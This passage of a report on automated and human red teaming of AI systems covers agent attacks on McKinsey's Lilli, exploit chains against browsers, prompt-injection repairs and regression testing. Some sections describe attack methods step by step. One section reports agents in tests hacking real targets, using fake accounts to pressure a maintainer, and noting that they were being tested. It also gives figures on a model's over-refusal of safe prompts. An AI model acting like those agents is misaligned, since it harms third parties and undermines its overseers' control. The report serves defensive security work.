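Red teamers have to decide when to leave one problem and try another, as Quarkslab's testers did when they set aside the image route and pursued the script. But GPT-Red chose from ten tasks that people had already selected, all of which ended in the same kind of harm.

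GPT-Red can also plan a series of questions in which each answer informs the next question. In one exercise, it worked out a secret PIN by dividing the possible numbers into groups, finding out which group contained the PIN, and dividing that group again. The attack takes several steps, but they all exploit the same weakness in the model.

### A break-in that started from a domain name

In February 2026, the security startup CodeWall sent an autonomous agent to attack Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Lilli answers questions, analyses documents and searches the firm's research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no login details and gained full read and write access to Lilli's main database within two hours.

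The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other software can send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. The developers had protected the text of each search with parameterised queries, the usual defense against SQL injection. But the application copied the names of the data fields directly into the database command. The agent noticed these names in error messages. It used the errors from fifteen attempts to work out how the command was built, until the database returned real records.

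Each step made the next possible. The documentation identified the endpoints, the missing login check let an outsider use them, and the injection opened the database. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could also have changed how the assistant answered McKinsey's consultants, for example by subtly altering its financial advice. This is an inference from the write access, and CodeWall doesn't report trying it.

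CodeWall also highlights that the agent combined the SQL injection with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall doesn't explain what the second flaw added. If the histories were in the database the agent could already read, the agent gained nothing from it.

The attack didn't depend on fooling the language model. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, who described the flaws as classic application security failures that happened to reach an AI system. GPT-Red attacked only through what the model read. Neither program combined a prompt injection with flaws in the surrounding software, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did.

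McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability on March 11 and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

CodeWall's figures don't necessarily contradict that statement. The 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts it lists are what the agent could reach, and CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their impact. CodeWall's report may still conflict with the statement, because it also says that staff used the chats to discuss client work. Neither includes logs showing which records the agent opened.

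CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff read and amended his company's post before publication, which makes the technical description more credible. But CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, is the only source for the claim that nobody helped the agent during the attack.

### Longer chains in ordinary software

The strongest evidence that programs can combine several weaknesses comes from targets that aren't language models. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains from an unreleased research model. Two, against Chrome and Safari, needed one click from the victim. A third ran code on Linux computers without any action by the user. A fourth bypassed the Android lock screen, and the fifth remotely put Windows computers out of service.

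Browsers run a web page's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment separated from the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and at least one more to get out. According to TECH+'s Japanese report *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), Anthropic's Chrome attack combined four flaws and ran code outside the sandbox. The experiments took place in a research environment, and there was no confirmed use against real victims. Patches are available for the flaws Anthropic reported, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

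Publicly available models can help with such work too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used one to build a three-flaw attack on Chrome in six days. The attack could run code on Windows. Google has fixed all three flaws. People worked alongside the model, so the attack doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

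Anthropic's researchers gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, very little help in finding vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes how they put a program's code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it work. The model read the code, ran the program, used debugging tools when necessary, and wrote a report with a proof of concept. People reviewed 198 of the findings. The researchers hadn't explicitly trained the model for this work and attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, later models will probably get better at attacking software even without being trained for it.

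Programs like these suit an automated search because the model can run a private copy as often as needed and quickly check whether an attack works. Someone attacking a hosted assistant may see only its answers, which can vary from one attempt to the next. But much of the attack path through a language model system can be ordinary software. An agent that can combine four flaws in Chrome could plausibly have found and combined Quarkslab's readable cookie and missing ownership check.

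The startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its agents had also found ways into Anthropic's live business systems, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software, then reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. At the time of the report, nobody had named the flaws or the software, so outsiders couldn't tell how many flaws the agents had combined.

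The 12-hour figure may not include earlier work. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the decision to change targets made the attack possible, and it isn't clear whether a person or an agent made that decision.

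### Choosing a target and judging the harm

People left different amounts of choice to the software in the three attacks on language model systems.

| Target | Who chose the target | Goal | Access and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine agent | OpenAI's researchers | Three exact outcomes | A description and a realistic simulation |
| Coding agent | OpenAI's researchers | Ten data theft tasks, in any order | Repeated attempts, with lessons carried between tasks |
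| McKinsey's Lilli | A model suggested it from a person's criteria | Not published | A domain name |

Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to identify high-profile organisations that had public guidelines for reporting flaws and met a few other criteria. According to CodeWall, the agent suggested McKinsey because it had such a policy and had recently updated Lilli. Price's criteria had already narrowed the options considerably, and CodeWall made the decision to go ahead. Still, a recently changed product at a large company is a sensible target, and a human tester might have picked it for the same reasons.

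Models were already helping to set narrower goals in 2024, when OpenAI used one to generate specific forbidden requests after people had chosen the general type of harm, such as illicit advice. A current model could presumably read a product's documentation and work out that patient records matter more than a lunch menu. It would have more trouble with facts that nobody wrote down, such as which ordinary-looking folder contains plans for a merger. Human testers learn such things by asking the staff, and an agent could too if the company let it, so the difficulty is partly due to limited access.

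CodeWall published a few words of its agent's reasoning, including "This is devastating", which appeared when the agent found how much data it could reach. The severity of exposing tens of millions of private messages is easy to judge, but people disagree about harder cases. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what its findings meant for national security. But Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). A fair test of an agent's severity ratings would compare them with several experts' ratings and account for how often the experts disagree.

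### Agents that went beyond their tests

An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. The same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Chowdhary adds that Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations during the company's own tests.

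These agents could act against real targets, though their developers hadn't intended them to. The UK institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), also shows that a model may recognise harm without avoiding it. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it about such an attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

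A red team therefore can't rely on an agent to respect a limit just because it can explain the limit correctly. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave against a real target.

People also disagree about whether the attack on Lilli was authorised. Price told The Stack that following McKinsey's disclosure policy counted, "in our view", as explicit authorisation. McKinsey's statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", which implies that the company disagreed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* also describes the access as unauthorised. Red teaming is by definition authorised, so the attack was a red team exercise only if following the policy counted as authorisation.

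A company can invite people to report flaws without allowing every method of looking for them. CodeWall chose targets because they had a disclosure policy, which is a reasonable way to start, but someone still has to check what each policy allows. Even formal permission may not prevent a dispute. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme, but Anthropic accused it of breaking some of the rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

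### The case for leaving the work to agents

Price put the cost of the Lilli attack at $20 in tokens, which would buy less than nine minutes of work at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid their human experts. That excludes the cost of building the agent and of attacking any targets it failed to break. If the agent had broken only one target in a hundred at $20 per target, each success would have cost $2,000, which would still be cheap for access to a large company's database.

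At such prices, a company could test a product after every change instead of once or twice a year. Attackers can use agents too. Chowdhary cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. A company that waits months for a human red team could leave a flaw open to criminals in the meantime.

OpenAI argues in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that human red teaming takes too long to keep up with new models and can't produce enough varied attacks for training. But it plans to keep using human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red.

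Adding a person to the process doesn't always make it safer. Microsoft's red team found that, in the agents it tested, safeguards relying on human approval failed more consistently than other safeguards. A tester who has to approve every request from an attacking agent might soon start approving them without reading, and the oversight would then have little benefit.

### The case for human direction

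The published successes don't show how often agents fail. CodeWall describes one target, and neither its post nor Price's interview gives the number of others the agent attacked. OpenAI ran its vending machine attack on a single system, using a simulation that most attackers wouldn't have. If a company replaced its testers with an agent on this evidence and the agent found nothing, the company wouldn't know whether the product was secure or the agent had missed something.

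Human testers can also notice and report problems that a test's designers didn't anticipate, even when those problems fall outside their instructions, although they can miss them too. An agent asked only to steal data may never report that the same product gives dangerous medical advice.

Both objections are about ability and the evidence for it, so better agents and experiments could resolve them. An agent might learn to propose its own goals, estimate the chance that it has missed something, and explain a flaw to the developers. The browser attacks make it risky to assume that programs can't carry out a long plan or connect flaws in different components. It is too early to say that agents can match people on complete language model systems, but it would be unwise to plan as if they never will.

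### Permission and responsibility

Even if agents overcame every technical limit, they would still need permission to attack a system. An agent that predicted harm better than every human tester would have no more right to open McKinsey's database than a beginner would, because only McKinsey or a law could give it that right.

Responsibility doesn't depend on the agent's ability either. If a test deletes a hospital's records, the hospital needs someone to explain what happened, help restore the data, and pay for the damage. An agent can keep an accurate log and may do the repairs, but it has no money or legal standing of its own. A person or company has to accept responsibility before the test begins, because it's possible that nobody will volunteer once something has gone wrong.

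People can set the limits of a test and let an agent choose the attacks. For example, a company could authorise an agent to test any of the company's systems at any hour, as long as it used only test accounts and never changed live data. People would decide which systems to include, how much disruption to accept, and when the agent must stop. Within those limits, the agent could find weaknesses, combine them and demonstrate the impact without asking for approval at each step.

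The company would need to enforce the limits with software that the agent can't change, such as network rules and restricted accounts, because the July incidents show that instructions alone may not be enough. It would also have to consider other companies' systems. For example, Anthropic can permit tests of its own accounts in a supplier's sales software, but the supplier may have to agree before an agent attacks the software itself. If an agent discovers a connection to another company's system during a test, it should stop until someone with the authority to decide says whether it can continue.

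## From a demonstration to repairs and new tests

Developers can rarely fix everything on a tester's list at once, and a demonstration helps them decide what to fix first. Quarkslab's customer might have left a cookie setting for a later release if the testers hadn't used it to take over an administrator's account. A demonstration also shows which steps the attack depends on, and developers can rerun it after the repair.

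### Blocking a prompt, fixing the cause and limiting the damage

The quickest response to Quarkslab's attack would be to block the prompt that made the model write a script. That would stop anyone who copied the prompt, but an attacker could get the same script with different wording. Such a block is useful mainly while developers work on a better repair.

Quarkslab's main recommendation, which addresses the cause, is that developers treat the model as untrusted and validate and encode every response. Encoding turns the characters that mark web page code into ordinary text, so the browser displays a script instead of running it. This works whatever the prompt contains, and even if the model writes a script by accident.

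Developers can also limit the damage by planning for the model to be fooled. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise them to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in that input. For example, an assistant can't leak a patient's full record if it never receives it. In the video application that Microsoft tested, updating the outdated component fixed the flaw, and cutting that component off from the network would limit the harm from the next one.

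Limiting the damage matters most for prompt injection, because developers can't fully fix the cause. In the earlier example, an emailed attack succeeds 25.2% of the time. If better training halves the rate at which the model follows the injected instructions, the attack still succeeds 12.6% of the time, and an attacker with ten independent tries has a 74% chance of at least one success. A code change that stops the interface from sending data out blocks that path every time. Developers should therefore usually look first for a step in the attack that ordinary code controls.

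CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI blocked within one business day, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed. Training a model to resist hijacking usually takes much longer, so engineers probably repaired the software flaws or changed the protections around the agent. If so, they stopped this attack, but other text might still have hijacked the agent.

### Paths that a repair leaves open

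The table shows how each of four possible repairs, applied alone, would affect the harms in Quarkslab's article. The entries are inferences from how the attack worked, not test results. Quarkslab's published recommendations include all the repairs except the cookie setting.

| Repair | Takeover of an administrator's account | Reading another patient's conversation | Theft of medical data through an image |
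|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the model's output | Blocked | Still possible | Blocked only if the repair also covers images |
| Strict content security policy | Blocked if the policy stops injected scripts | Still possible | Blocked if the policy restricts where images come from |
| Stop scripts from reading the cookie | Harder, but a script could still act while the page is open | Still possible | Still possible |
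| Check who owns a conversation | Blocked unless the attacker finds another way to deliver the script | Blocked | Still possible |

No single repair reliably prevents all three harms. Quarkslab puts output handling first, which makes sense for stopping the takeover. A company more worried about patients' privacy could reasonably start with the ownership check, since it also blocks the known route to the administrator.

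Developers can use the same method on a larger system. They list the known paths to serious harm, look for repairs that each block several paths, and continue until every path is blocked. Paths to the worst harms are worth blocking in two places, in case one repair fails.

The list will leave out paths that nobody has found, so testers should search again after the repair. *PI-Hunter* (2026) automates this for prompt injection by patching each path it finds and then looking for others, though it leaves the design of a lasting repair to developers. Conventional software has the same problem. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes inputs to crash vulnerable programs. Some of its inputs also crashed the patched versions, so either the patch was incomplete or the agent had found another flaw.

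### From an attack path to regression tests

A regression test reruns automatically to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a free tool that runs such tests whenever developers change an agent. Microsoft built it on PyRIT, but intends it for engineers making a product rather than security researchers examining a finished one. RAMPART can check what the agent wrote, which tools it used, and what changed as a result of using them.

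Quarkslab's path would need a test for each step. To test the output handling, developers could give the interface a fixed answer containing a harmless script and check that the browser doesn't run it. This test should leave out the model. Otherwise, it might pass only because the model happened not to write the script. A test for the cookie would log in and check that scripts can't read it. A test for the ownership check would use one patient's account to request another patient's conversation and check that the request is refused.

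The developers also need to test the whole path, starting from an ordinary account and trying to take over a test administrator's session. This can catch faults that the separate tests miss. In SearchLeak, for example, the browser displayed Copilot's answer before Microsoft's software had made it safe, so a test that supplied a finished answer would have passed despite this fault.

The whole-path test isn't enough by itself either. Suppose an update accidentally removes the output encoding while the ownership check still works. The whole-path test passes because the attacker can't deliver the script. Only the encoding test shows the developers that they have lost a layer of protection.

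Each test of the model should have variants that change the wording, language or position of the attack but exploit the same cause. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, described an example to Help Net Security in *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. Incident responders used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of a reported vulnerability, measured how well each one worked, applied repairs and tested the variants again. Kumar said this took hours instead of weeks, but gave no success rates before or after the repair. The variants also need to use different techniques, because a hundred rewordings of one trick would add little, just as duplicate attacks add little to a model's training.

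A repair could pass all these tests by making the product useless. RAMPART therefore has both attacks, which check for behaviour the agent shouldn't show, and probes, which check for behaviour it should (Microsoft). A probe for the medical assistant might check that patients can still open their own conversations. Developers should also run the attack tests on the unrepaired version, since a test that passes on that version can't detect the fault.

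### How many times a test should pass

An ownership check should work every time, so one failure is enough to reject a repair. Tests that involve a model need repeated runs. The example in Microsoft's *CI Integration*, a guide to running RAMPART automatically, uses ten runs and passes the agent if at least 80% are safe. The guide also states that any unsafe run fails the whole group, which contradicts the 80% rule.

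A system on which an attack succeeds 25.2% of the time would pass the 80% rule in about 52% of tests, but the stricter rule in only about 5%. Microsoft offers 80% as an example, not as a recommendation for every harm. A team might accept it for an agent that occasionally adds a silly phrase to a summary, but it is far too low for theft of medical records.

If an attack fails in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses ten runs to check software patches written by a model, and accepts a patch only if none of the runs triggers the flaw. The patched program must also build correctly and pass both its existing tests and a new test from its developers. Ten runs are more reasonable for software flaws than for prompt injections, because most software flaws appear every time.

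Developers also have to run tests when they haven't changed the product's code, because a supplier may have updated the model. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends scheduled scans. It calls it a security regression when an agent that passed every scenario at deployment fails new ones after a model update. That may be wrong, because the old model might have failed the new scenarios too. If the old version is still available, developers can check by running the new tests on both versions.

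### What replayed attacks can measure

Replaying old attacks shows whether they still work, but not whether an attacker could write new ones that do. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, none of the recorded human attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition worked, but a few of GPT-Red's new attacks in the same setting did.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on harder material that they had left out of its training: the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, some collections of tasks, and the whole field of agentic coding. They had trained it on the weaker half of the attacks.

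| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded | Whether attacks written for older models still work |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the same setting | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | Resistance to an attacker that can test and revise its text |
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, and tasks left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% | Whether its training carries over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks |

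The attacks in the first row come from a benchmark of 2,679 that the competition's organisers built by taking up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario (Dziemian and colleagues). All of them had beaten an older model, but nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is immune to prompt injection. The last row may make the model look worse than it is, because Wallace and colleagues warn that label errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

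The 4% figure could overstate or understate the risk to users. OpenAI's products have extra protections, which could make the real rate lower. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. Even at a 4% success rate, someone making 25 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Each of GPT-Red's attempts took more work than sending one email, because GPT-Red could test drafts on the model first.

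A developer should keep the old attacks as regression tests, because a later model could be vulnerable to them again. The developer should also pay for new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run competitions every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair to train its small Phi-3 models, a process that *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, engineers assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the model on them and used automated tests to choose versions for the red team to attack. The engineers then used the red team's findings to choose examples for the next round.

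The red team imitated a typical user who simply asks for harmful content and a more skilled one who tries encodings, known jailbreaks and gradual escalation. PyRIT sent and scored many of the attacks, and people checked and corrected the scores. The testers wrote the messages themselves for the skilled user's longer conversations.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts the red team had used, and the red team's feedback had also shaped the training data. The figure therefore partly reflects resistance to familiar attacks and may overstate the improvement against new ones. When the red team later tested a related model, Phi-3.5-MoE, role-playing over several turns still produced harmful content in every language the team tried.

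The finished models also refused some harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama-3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts, 81.5%, but only 2.4% of the safe ones. Some over-refusal may be unavoidable with safety training, but this comparison suggests that Phi-3-medium refused more safe prompts than necessary.

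Bullwinkel and colleagues want such rounds to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, but they don't expect them to make a system unbreakable. They also warn that a repair can create new risks, which is another reason to attack the system again afterwards.

From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. More than a dozen detailed reports led to changes in the product's code, OpenAI's policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Near the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably lose their account. This is OpenAI's account of the institute's view, and it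 includes no figures for the effort an attack took before and after the work.

### Why organisations may not act

A convincing demonstration doesn't guarantee a repair. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could require expensive changes and delay the launch.

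One tester's team paused the sensors that supplied data to an AI weather prediction system. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design. The tester said the leaders were furious and ordered the team to halt its attacks. On the fifth day of another exercise, a different tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In both cases, managers seem to have become less willing to hear about the findings because they were serious.

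Ren and colleagues call this "resistance" and distinguish it from "inertia", in which a team stops looking in useful places. One manager told testers not to bother with attacks described online, because engineers "would have fixed it already". A regression test would have checked that assumption with little effort. Testers who worked closely with a model's developers could also start to think like them, which made their attacks more predictable.

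The researchers use "mediocracy" for organisations that do only enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would notice a different company. Other testers worked from lists of banned words, but a product can pass that kind of test and still let an attacker read every customer's messages.

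The study can't show how common these problems are, because Ren and colleagues found some participants through other participants, more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers. But some of the problems also occur outside China. Microsoft reports that red teams often find design mistakes when a system is largely built, and that lessons from red teaming tend to stay in reports on individual products. Its Clarity tool gives developers questions about possible failures before they write any code. In a review of a year of agent testing, Microsoft also says that some protections, such as verifying the identity of each agent in a group, are difficult to add later.

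At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and product teams repair them, so someone outside the red team has to be responsible for each finding. Before testing starts, a company can name the person who will fix each type of flaw, set deadlines and decide who may accept a risk in writing. It can also block a release when a serious regression test fails. A manager could still override the block, but only openly.

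### When human effort is worth the cost

A company can make a rough estimate of what a human tester would add:

Expected benefit = chance of finding a serious path that software would miss × chance that the company repairs it × expected loss the repair would prevent

Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of finding such a path, the company would repair it 80% of the time, and the repair would prevent an expected loss of $100,000. The expected benefit is $8,000. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost about $2,800 at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the test is worth paying for if the expected cost of the repair is less than $5,200. If managers would repair only 20% of serious findings, the expected benefit falls to $2,000, which is less than the cost of the expert's time, and the company should fix its own procedures before hiring more testers.

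These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to guess its own. Some harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user, have no sensible price. Still, the estimate suggests that software should run first and handle the repetitive work. People should investigate when a change gives the system new powers or exposes it to new users or outside content, when nobody can explain a hit, or when a failure could cause severe harm. For example, if an email assistant gains the ability to send messages, a person should look for new paths to harm even if every old test passes, whereas rerunning the tests is enough if developers have only changed the colour of its buttons.
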